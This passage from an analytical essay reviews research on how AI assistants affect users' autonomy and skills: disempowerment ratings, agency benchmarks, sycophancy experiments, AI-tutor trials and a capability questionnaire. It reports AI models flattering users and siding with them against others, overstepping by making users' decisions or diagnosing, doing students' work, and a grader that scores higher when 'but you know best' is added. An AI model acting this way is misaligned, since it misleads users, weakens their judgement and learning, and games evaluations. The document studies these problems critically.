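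People began to ask about more personal matters, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest domains. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the increase, but the rise took several months, and a change caused only by a new model should have appeared at once. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in the assistant. Or the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users have a reason to complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those that users rate. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the figures are not good evidence that Claude itself became more disempowering.

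In the same ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential harm was to users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval was also above average where users had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where transcripts contained signs of actual harm to value judgements or actions, partly because those signs often included regret. Using a satisfaction score would therefore have identified some of the users who regretted a message, but classed most of those who adopted false beliefs as satisfied.

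This matters for training because developers often reward an assistant's answers using a *preference model*, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer. To test whether such a model would reward disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations that invited it, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large batches. If the model favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selected replies should have risen with batch size, but it neither rose nor fell much. The preference model did better than user approval alone would suggest, but it did not reliably reduce disempowering replies.

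The grader in that test sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer could therefore improve an assistant's score by adding the phrase, without changing what users do.

### What the three axes leave out

Sharma and colleagues do not cite Doyal and Gough, but the three axes fit most of the six signs of minimal autonomy quite well.

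| Axis | Nearest signs in Doyal and Gough | What a transcript can show |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | Forming beliefs; understanding the practical limits on one's actions | The assistant confirms a claim that is false or that nobody could know |
| Authentic value judgements | Forming aims, and keeping them consistent | The user asks whether she is a good person and accepts the verdict |
| Actions in line with values | Seeing one's actions as one's own; taking responsibility for them | The user sends a script, then disowns it |

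Having enough confidence to want to act is the sign with no axis of its own. Reliance comes closest, since Sharma and colleagues say it can indicate "diminished trust in one's own judgment", but they treat it as a risk factor. Critical autonomy is missing altogether, because a user could hold accurate beliefs and act on her values without ever questioning a rule of her own society.

A larger difference is that Doyal and Gough describe an ability, while situational disempowerment, as Sharma and colleagues put it, "concerns outcomes, not capacities". The man whose public comment misstated his views counts as disempowered even though he could have written a good one himself. Conversely, losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. Under this definition, someone who has GPS is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate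 by the stars.

Joan's conversations, for example, would probably each get the best rating on all three axes, because the letters she sends are accurate and say what she wants. Her growing ignorance of her own deadlines would appear only if it led her into a mistake and she mentioned it.

The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation. If a user asks on Monday whether to ring her sister, on Tuesday whether to take a day off and on Wednesday what to cook, all in separate chats, each looks like a mild request for input. Only someone who could read all three would notice a pattern. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues recommend conducting interviews and studying several sessions together.

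### Tests of the assistant's side of the conversation

Assistants are hard to compare using real conversations because each has different users with different problems. A benchmark avoids this by giving every model the same requests. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they expected to support human agency, which they define as the capacity to willfully shape one's future through action. They used one AI model to write and select 500 simulated requests for each behaviour and another to score the replies. Every reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. In the learning test, a reply that gives away the final answer loses seven.

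| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicts with money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and says he will act on it | 39.2% |
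| Encourage learning | Asks to be guided without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the model become, say, her boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something crucial | 24.2% |

The first three behaviours correspond roughly to Sharma and colleagues' axes of values, beliefs and actions. The learning test goes beyond these axes because it concerns what the user will be able to do later.

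A good score on one behaviour did not guarantee a good score on another. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. xAI's models did best at correcting misinformation but worst at leaving decisions to the user. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%. However, many older models almost never asked clarifying questions, while the newest at the time, such as GPT-5, often did. All these models are now at least a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to today's assistants, but they still give reason not to assume that progress in model abilities will by itself protect users' agency.

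When 468 people marked a sample of the replies for how well each supported agency, their agreement with one another was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI marker's scores agreed better with the average human score, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore call their benchmark a diagnostic tool and discourage its use as a leaderboard or a target.

Each of those tests consists of one request and one reply. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) added a simulated user who keeps talking for up to six turns and pushes for the wrong kind of help. They gathered 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench, and ran 48,540 conversations with ten recent models. The models showed a desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for one, and avoided an undesirable behaviour in 53.1% of the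 tests designed to provoke one.

The models were weakest in learning and skill development, where they did the helpful thing 45.9% of the time and avoided the harmful thing, such as doing a student's analysis for her, 16.3% of the time. For agency and purpose, the figures were 56.0% and 43.9%.

Testing only a model's first or last reply can miss a lapse in between, as one conversation shows. A simulated user was torn between a secure but stagnant job and a promising one in a more expensive city, far from family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra, the model with the best overall scores, began by offering a way to weigh the two and asking what she could afford. When she grew impatient and demanded a definite answer, Terra told her to turn the offer down. She questioned this, and Terra said it had been too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs.

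The severity of the lapse is debatable, since the user had asked repeatedly for a straight answer. Experts who reviewed a sample of conversations judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of them. The failure rates therefore indicate how models behave under pressure, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against reading them as the frequency of such behaviour in ordinary use. Outside experts thought the example conversations tested the criterion properly in 20 of 33 assessments and were unsure in ten. No model passed any of the tests for avoiding intrusion on users' planning, and the researchers want to check the scoring before accepting such a uniform result.

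Such benchmarks can show whether a model offers what users need to make an informed choice, and whether a new version offers less of it than the old one. But they don't involve users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that passing a test of agency support does not show that people become more autonomous. A student may skip the guiding questions and paste in her friend's answer, and being firmly told to take a job may make a man certain he doesn't want it.

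### Experiments on sycophancy

To learn how replies change people's judgement, researchers have to randomly assign people different replies. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common sycophancy was. The eleven models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When given posts from an internet forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

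They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In an exploratory analysis in the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, published under the same title), the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and included less about that person's point of view, which suggests a likely mechanism. Users who don't hear the other side make a less informed choice, even if everything they read is true.

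People may not have done what they said they would do about a quarrel. The experiment also had no group without an assistant, so it compares two kinds of AI advice and cannot show whether either is worse than taking time to think without AI.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone has seen some evidence, *d*₀, and forms a guess, *h*\*, about the rule behind it. She tells a chatbot her guess, and it replies with an example, *d*₁, chosen to fit. If she takes *d*₁ for independent evidence and updates correctly, then averaged over all the guesses and examples that could arise,

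E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

for every possible rule *h*. A crowd of such people ends up, on average, exactly where it began. Each individual, though, keeps receiving examples that fit her own guess and grows steadily surer of it.

In one experiment, 557 people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had three rounds to work out the rule behind them, with a chatbot supplying a new sequence each round. The rule was "even numbers", but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". The sequence 8, 10, 12 would seem to confirm that guess, while 2, 8, 14 would refute it. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5% of players found the rule. When GPT-5.1 supplied them with its normal behavior, only 5.9% did, yet these players' confidence rose about as much as that of players whose chatbot was instructed to agree with them. They became more confident without becoming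 better informed. However, the game gave the chatbot sole control over the evidence, which chatbots seldom have outside the experiment.

Effects may build up over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot for three weeks or went without one. Those with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. Their intellectual humility did not change relative to the neutral group. In a separate test of a single conversation, a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party more, or take that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. This is in tension with Cheng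 and colleagues' result. The studies asked different questions, but the comparison chatbot may matter too, since one that challenges a user's account could make her more willing to apologise, and a neutral one might not.

The best evidence that ordinary assistants help comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which included a comparison group without a chat. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, including how to invest, how much to give a stranger and what to forecast for the stock market. All of them stated their initial leaning, and some then consulted an AI model. The model was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who consulted it moved away from their initial leaning, and when a decision had a right answer, their choices were 0.12 standard deviations closer to it.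 Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% expected the model to push people further toward their initial leaning. A version instructed to flatter more helped less, but it still did not push people's choices further apart than they were without a chat.

The most likely explanation is that even a flattering adviser mentions things people hadn't thought of, which leaves them slightly better informed. The result is harder to interpret for questions of taste or morality, because people's choices may converge either because they reflected better or just because they shared an adviser. The only evidence for better reflection is the participants' own sense that they chose well.

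The studies also disagree about whether people want sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, while 54.6% of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one, mostly because they felt it understood them. The type of conversation may explain the difference, since someone choosing an investment wants to be right, while someone who has fallen out with her brother may want company. Users also can't be relied on to notice sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment with novices solving a technical problem, found that the vast majority could not tell a sycophantic chatbot from another one, and that participants gave both equally high ratings for helpfulness.

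### Help with consent to medical treatment

Medical consent is a good test of the positive case because medicine already holds that patients are owed an informed choice. A patient who agrees to an operation should understand what it involves and what the alternatives are, and should decide without undue pressure. In practice, she may have only ten minutes with a surgeon and a form full of unfamiliar terms.

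Suppose a woman of seventy is considering a knee replacement. At home, she can ask an assistant what the consent form means, ask again when she forgets, and find out what recovery is like for someone living alone on the third floor. She might realise that she cares most about getting to her allotment by spring, and go back to the surgeon with a question about timing. Her beliefs are then more accurate, and she signs the form in line with her own priority. The surgeon remains responsible for the advice and can correct anything the assistant got wrong. On Doyal and Gough's account, she is more autonomous than before, even though she has had more help.

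The evidence so far makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that an AI assistant could help patients make an informed choice about surgery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made slightly better decisions after a chat, but none of them was facing surgery. Google's trial of an agent that prepares patients for appointments had no comparison group without AI. Results from ImpactBench suggest that the danger is overstepping. On physical health, models did the helpful thing in 72.9% of tests but avoided the harmful thing in only 34.9%, mostly because they went as far as diagnosing or recommending drugs. An assistant for consent would have to explain the options without choosing among them. Sycophancy would also be a problem, since a patient who already leans towards the operation might hear mostly arguments in its favour.

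A hospital could test fairly directly whether an assistant helps patients make informed choices. It could randomly assign patients to receive either the usual leaflet or the leaflet and an assistant, then ask them to explain the operation in their own words, name an alternative and say why they prefer one to the other. Their answers would be better evidence of an informed choice than the transcripts, which may contain perfect explanations that patients didn't read.

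### People who would rather not decide

Some users may want somebody else to decide. Sharma and colleagues concede that the high approval of flagged conversations could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A widower who detests financial paperwork and lets an assistant choose his savings account is not obviously worse off than one who leaves the choice to his daughter.

Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring is not in itself disempowering. Children defer to their parents, and some adults willingly choose relationships in which they give up authority. They consider deference disempowering if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions against the person's values, and most worrying without informed consent or safeguards.

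This is a reasonable answer, but their ratings can't reflect it. The rating for action potential rises with the amount a user delegates, so a widower who has thought the matter over gets the same rating as one who has drifted into asking about everything. That fits the word "potential", but the published rates therefore include an unknown number of people who are content to defer. HumanAgencyBench has a similar difficulty. Its test of important decisions assumes that people should not rely on current models for such decisions in a brief exchange. That assumption is partly a judgement about the quality of the advice, and it weakens as models improve.

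Doyal and Gough's definition suggests asking whether the widower made an informed choice to defer. He would need to know roughly what he is handing over, that the assistant can be wrong, and what he would want it to aim for. An interviewer could ask him about each. Sen's comparison of fasting with starving adds the condition that he must still be able to decide for himself. If he knew those three things in January, his choice was informed then, but by December he may no longer be able to decide for himself, and nothing he typed in January would show that.

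## What users can do without the assistant after using it

The direct way to find out whether the widower can still choose a savings account for himself is to ask him to do it without the assistant. This test measures his internal capability, the part of a combined capability that lies in his own abilities.

### Three scores

A trial of how an assistant affects a skill needs three scores from each person:

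- **Starting score:** how well she does the task before she has used the assistant.
- **Assisted score:** how well she does it with the assistant.
- **Unaided score:** how well she does it afterwards, without the assistant.

The trial also needs a comparison group that never gets the assistant. In a made-up example, an examiner marks bookkeepers' tax returns out of 100.

| Group | Starting score | Assisted score | Unaided score |
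|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced bookkeepers with an assistant | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| Experienced bookkeepers without one | 70 | – | 70 |
| Trainees with an assistant | 30 | 90 | 40 |
| Trainees without one | 30 | – | 55 |

The experienced bookkeepers did much better while they had the assistant, but worse than before once it was gone. To find the assistant's effect on what they can do alone, we subtract the comparison group's change from theirs: (60 − 70) − (70 − 70) = −10. For the trainees, the effect is (40 − 30) − (55 − 30) = −15. The trainees do better alone than they did at the start, but they would have improved more without the assistant.

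*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones. It argues that current data on AI use reveal far more about the use of existing skills. A manager who saw only the finished tax returns would notice that both groups had reached 90.

### Experiments in which unaided scores fell

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a trial that gave nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school one of three kinds of help with mathematics practice. One group used a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. Another used a version with safeguards that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only traditional resources such as textbooks. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms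 in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17% worse on the test afterwards. Students with the safeguarded version solved 127% more practice problems but did no better or worse on the test than the textbook group. The safeguards prevented the harm, but the improvement in practice brought no extra learning. Assisted scores ranked the two chatbots correctly but greatly overstated how much students learned from either.

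*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that collected all three scores. The 585 American adults in the analysis worked on three easy fraction problems, then eleven more with or without GPT-5, then a final three alone. On the final three, people who had used GPT-5 got 71% right and the others got 77%.

The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to multiply fractions. More likely, the people with GPT-5 had practised less or had become less willing to try. In an earlier version of the experiment, the GPT-5 group skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the comparison group, though the exclusion rule may have left more weak students in the GPT-5 group. In the improved version, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Participants also lost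 no money by skipping, so they may have given up more readily than they would at work.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an assistant running on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, and the group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That group was not significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had fixed them themselves.

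In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and after stricter warnings 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens. An unsupervised online test of what people can do unaided could easily miss a loss of skill, because people who had lost it would get help.

From the recordings, they identified six ways in which people used the assistant.

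| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code herself | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
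| Repeatedly asked the assistant to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the differences may partly reflect who was in each group. Still, the best and fourth-best groups both had the assistant write their code, and of the two, only the best group then asked about it.

### Trials lasting weeks or months

A quiz given an hour after someone uses an assistant can't measure the effects of using one all year, but researchers have now run several longer trials in education. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested AI tutors in schools. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) and *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied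 university students. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. An improvement of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to above 60% of it.

| Trial | Students | Length | Final measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 secondary students in Sierra Leone | 8 weeks | Mathematics test | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Students in remedial mathematics at 18 Tennessee middle schools | 2 school years | District mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
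| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates at one US university | 1 semester | Final course grade | −0.37 |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students at 19 universities | 3 semesters in all | Supervised exams without AI | +0.32 |

In Sierra Leone, teachers set the goals for each lesson, had students work in pairs with Google's assistant Gemini, and then led a class discussion. An outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Comparison classes had the same number of mathematics lessons, so extra teaching time can't explain the gain, although the structured pair work might explain some of it. Stronger students gained most. The reported figures imply that a student who began one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. Google suspects that low motivation and weak reading or digital skills, which Sen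 would call personal conversion factors, held such students back.

The Tennessee trial provides little evidence about the effects of using an AI tutor, because students seldom used the one they had, Khanmigo. It was one click away while they practised on the Khan Academy website, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of the days she practised. Students asked for its help in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Their gains were about what one would expect from Khan Academy without AI, based on other research.

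The two university trials seem to contradict each other. At the single US university, the negative effect of 0.37 comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses, the negative effect was 0.29 and statistically weaker. Students with the tutor also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. The losses were more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university.

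However, final grades do not purely measure what students can do unaided, because they can include homework and participation and depend on how strictly each of only 30 instructors marks. Li and colleagues used a better measure. They compared exam scores with those from the same instructor's earlier classes and excluded exams on which students might have used AI. They had a good reason for this exclusion, although they added it after the trial had begun.

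Li and colleagues attribute their positive result to letting instructors design tools for their own classes, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients for students to interview. This is plausible, but instructors in the other trial also chose the tutor's materials and could choose between direct instruction and tutoring. Chance may also account for some of the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the positive result runs from 0.06 to 0.59. The comparison classes in Li and colleagues' trial could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home. The trial therefore suggests that a well-designed tool is better than whatever students do on their own, which may include a lot of copying, but it does not show that AI is better than no AI.

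AI tutors can also teach about as well as people, at least for one exam. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that the two kinds of tutoring produced equivalent gains. It counted gains as equivalent if they were within 0.25 standard deviations of each other, a margin nearly as large as the whole effect in Sierra Leone.

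The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and compared how their scores changed as they took up AI at different times. Their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished homework 30% faster, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the high school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so some may have started because they were already losing interest in school, which would exaggerate the estimated harm. But if the delay is real, a trial lasting eight weeks or a semester could miss most of the harm.

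### What separates learning from loss

The amount of use alone is a poor predictor of what users can do without the assistant. In China, students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five or more hours lost 30%, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*. But in Sierra Leone, each extra hour with Gemini improved scores slightly.

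A better guide is whether users still do the part of the work that teaches the skill. Strömberg and colleagues found the losses concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework suspiciously fast and with high marks. Those who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. In the fractions experiment, people who mainly asked GPT-5 for answers got 65% of the final problems right, while those who asked for hints or clarifications got 76%, almost the same as the comparison group. In Sierra Leone, only 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers.

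An essay-writing experiment by Germán Reyes produced the opposite pattern to the one in the Turkish school. Students' essays were hardly better while they had AI, but when they wrote alone a week later, their essays were better in style and relevance. They had spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. The later gains were larger among students who asked AI to explain concepts. Students who asked it to generate text wrote better essays at first, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote alone.

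Most of these comparisons have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's six groups. A student who asks for an explanation may already be keener to learn, so making everyone ask for explanations might achieve less than we would expect from the figures. The Turkish trial avoids this problem because the researchers decided who got hints. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) also randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to different designs. The most encouraging results on a later test came from building the AI into a program that made students master each topic before moving on, although those gains were only marginally significant.

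Restricting access does not always help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some university students an AI tutor from the start and made others read on their own first. Overall, access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations, but students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first. The students were rewarded for doing well on the exam, so they had a reason to use the tutor to learn, whereas homework gives students a reason to get the answer. Joan's letters are more like homework, because nobody will test her on them.

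Better models may not change this much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT. An assistant that is always right might make copying more tempting. In the fractions experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5 the correct solutions in advance, and most people still learned less.

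### Losing a skill one already has

Nearly everyone in these trials was learning. There is less evidence about people like Joan, who had already done her own paperwork for years. The best-known study is of doctors using software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy so that they can look more closely. This software is not conversational.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

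This resembles the fall from 70 to 60 among the experienced bookkeepers, but here there was no comparison group. Patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may vary with the season. Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have become less watchful without losing any skill. Adenomas are missed in either case, but the remedies differ, since a reminder might restore attention while a lost skill would take practice to regain.

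### When a lost skill is a lost capability

Suppose Joan's unaided score for tax letters has halved. There is a good argument that she has not lost a capability. A driver who has used satellite navigation for ten years may be bad at reading maps, yet he can reach every address he could reach before, and many that he would never have found. His internal capability has shrunk, but outside conditions have more than made up for it, so his combined capability has grown. Similarly, few people can shoe a horse any more, and hardly anyone regards that as a deprivation. On this view, an unaided test is a poor measure of what Joan can do, because it takes away a tool she normally has.

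This argument assumes that access to the tool is reliable. A company can close Joan's account, raise the price or replace the model with one that handles tax letters worse. Losing the skill also weakens her bargaining position, since a company can charge more to someone who can't manage without its product. London and Heidari's concern about domination therefore applies again, even if the company never takes advantage of her.

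But people depend on many things that someone could withdraw, including electricity and the post, so the possibility of withdrawal can't by itself make reliance a loss. It matters more whether Joan could recover in time. If her account closed in March and her next return were due in January, she could relearn the rules or find an accountant. Nadia had only until the date on her eviction notice. Competition between assistants also makes losing any one of them less serious. Researchers could measure recovery by giving people who do poorly on an unaided test an afternoon to practise, then testing them again. If the skill comes back that quickly, the low first score exaggerates the loss.

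A second reply is that people need some skills to judge the tool. A driver usually discovers a navigation error when he arrives at the wrong place, but Joan might not discover a mistake in a tax letter for years. Shen and Tamkin rank finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts above remembering exact syntax, because people who supervise AI-written code will need those skills more. Their participants who used AI fell furthest behind on finding errors. Joan likewise needs to spot a wrong deadline more than she needs to phrase a polite request, so an unaided test should score the two skills separately.

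As assistants improve, users have less reason to check their work. A chess player who corrected a modern chess program's moves would generally make them worse, and Joan's corrections to a tax calculation might also make it worse. She could also ask a second assistant to check the first. She may need less tax knowledge than she once had, but she still has to understand the letter she is sending, because only she knows whether it describes her circumstances correctly and asks for what she wants.

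A fall in someone's unaided score should count as erosion if she is likely to need the skill before she could recover it or find other help, or if she needs it to judge whether the assistant's work serves her purposes. Otherwise the fall is worth recording, but she can still do what she could before, even if she now needs help. The same conditions apply to a trainee who never acquires a skill. A trainee bookkeeper whose job will be to check tax returns prepared by an assistant needs to learn how to find mistakes, even if she never fills in another return by hand.

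### Reliance that a person would endorse

People also care about skills that they could safely do without. A retired teacher may want to keep writing her own letters because she enjoys it and they sound like her, while her neighbour may be happy never to write another. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes between these cases because it treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities.

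This is a better rule than always teaching or always doing the work, and it leaves the widower free to hand over his savings decisions. But Anthropic wrote it to guide a model's behaviour. A model given only a request for a letter has to guess whether the teacher or the neighbour sent it. Anthropic also earns money when people rely on Claude, which is a reason to ask users what they endorse instead of accepting the company's guess.

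To answer well, users need to know what they have lost or failed to learn by relying on the assistant, and they may not be able to tell from their general impressions. In the trial at 19 universities, exam scores rose but students' ratings of their courses did not. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had a better sense of what had happened, since those without AI reported learning more. An interviewer could show Joan her three scores, explain how people without an assistant had done, and ask whether she would make the same trade again.

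After a year of letting the assistant write her letters, Joan may no longer care about a skill she would once have been sorry to lose. A researcher could therefore ask her in January which skills she wants to keep, then test those skills and ask her again in December. If in January she wanted to keep track of her own deadlines but by December she no longer minds, the researcher should report both answers, because the change might be a considered decision or an adaptive preference.

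A user's considered decision to rely on an assistant doesn't settle the matter when someone else bears the loss. A doctor might be happy to let software find adenomas, but her patients would have to live with what she missed on a day when it wasn't working. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish school trial, has since studied 193 teachers in Turkey and more than 2,800 of their students in a draft paper called "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching". He told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to generate homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the results are not good enough. A teacher could fully endorse saving time this way, but testing her skills without AI would not show what her students had failed to learn.

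## Asking users about their own capability and autonomy

An unaided test shows whether Joan can still answer a tax letter, but nobody could test everything she might want to do, so researchers who want to know how her opportunities have changed overall have to ask her. Most survey questions are poorly suited to this because they record what people do. Asking a man whether he can see friends when he wants to gets closer to his capability than asking how often he saw them last week, though he then has to judge something that may not have happened.

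### ICECAP-A

ICECAP-A is a short questionnaire that health economists use to measure adults' capability. As Keeley, Al-Janabi and colleagues (2015) recount in *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*, its developers interviewed 36 people about what mattered in their lives, then settled the wording in 18 more interviews. The result was five attributes:

- **Stability:** feeling settled and secure.
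- **Attachment:** having love, friendship and support.
- **Autonomy:** being independent.
- **Achievement:** achieving and progressing.
- **Enjoyment:** having enjoyment and pleasure.

For each attribute, people choose one of four statements, from no capability (level 1) to full capability (level 4). The statements use phrases such as "I am able to" and "I can have" to direct attention to opportunities. Kinghorn and Afentou (2020), in *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, describe earlier interviews in which people thought aloud as they answered. Most understood the idea of capability, and some said they were capable of more than they actually did.

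Five answers with four possible levels each allow 1,024 combinations. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) gives each combination a single score, based on interviews with 413 adults in Great Britain. Each person saw 16 imaginary lives, such as one with plenty of achievement but little love or friendship, and picked the best and the worst thing about each. The more often people picked a level as best, and the less often as worst, the higher its weight. Flynn and colleagues adjusted for differences in how consistently people chose, then rescaled the weights so that a life at the lowest level of everything scores 0 and one at the highest scores 1.

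| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.0008 | 0.1013 | 0.1915 | 0.2221 |
| Attachment | −0.0239 | 0.0964 | 0.1890 | 0.2276 |
| Autonomy | 0.0063 | 0.0836 | 0.1560 | 0.1881 |
| Achievement | 0.0210 | 0.0909 | 0.1588 | 0.1811 |
| Enjoyment | −0.0026 | 0.0693 | 0.1540 | 0.1811 |

Suppose Joan answers the questionnaire just before she starts using the assistant and again six months later. Her answers here are invented, but the weights are real. At first she chooses level 2 for stability, because official letters worry her, level 4 for autonomy and level 3 for everything else:

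0.1013 + 0.1890 + 0.1881 + 0.1588 + 0.1540 = 0.7912

Six months later, the letters no longer worry her and her evenings are free, so stability rises to 3 and enjoyment to 4. She feels a little less independent, so autonomy falls to 3:

0.1915 + 0.1890 + 0.1560 + 0.1588 + 0.1811 = 0.8764

Her total score has risen by 0.085, although her autonomy has fallen. The fall in autonomy lowers the total by only 0.032 because the weights change least near the top of the scale. A fall from level 2 to level 1 would have lowered it by 0.077. This pattern suits a health service that wants to help the worst off first, but it makes the total a poor way to detect a loss early. Anyone using ICECAP-A to assess an assistant should therefore report the five answers as well as the total.

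### Whether ICECAP-A measures capability

Mitchell, Al-Janabi and colleagues (2017) used an online survey in four English-speaking countries for *Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression*. They predicted which ICECAP-A answers would be associated with which symptoms of depression, and the data fully supported their predictions. Questionnaires about depression and distress also explained more of the variation in ICECAP-A scores than a standard health questionnaire did.

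That is what one would expect if depression deprives people of opportunities. But depression also makes people see fewer opportunities than they have, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two effects. Similarly, if an assistant cheered its users up, their scores might rise because they had more options or because they felt better about the ones they already had.

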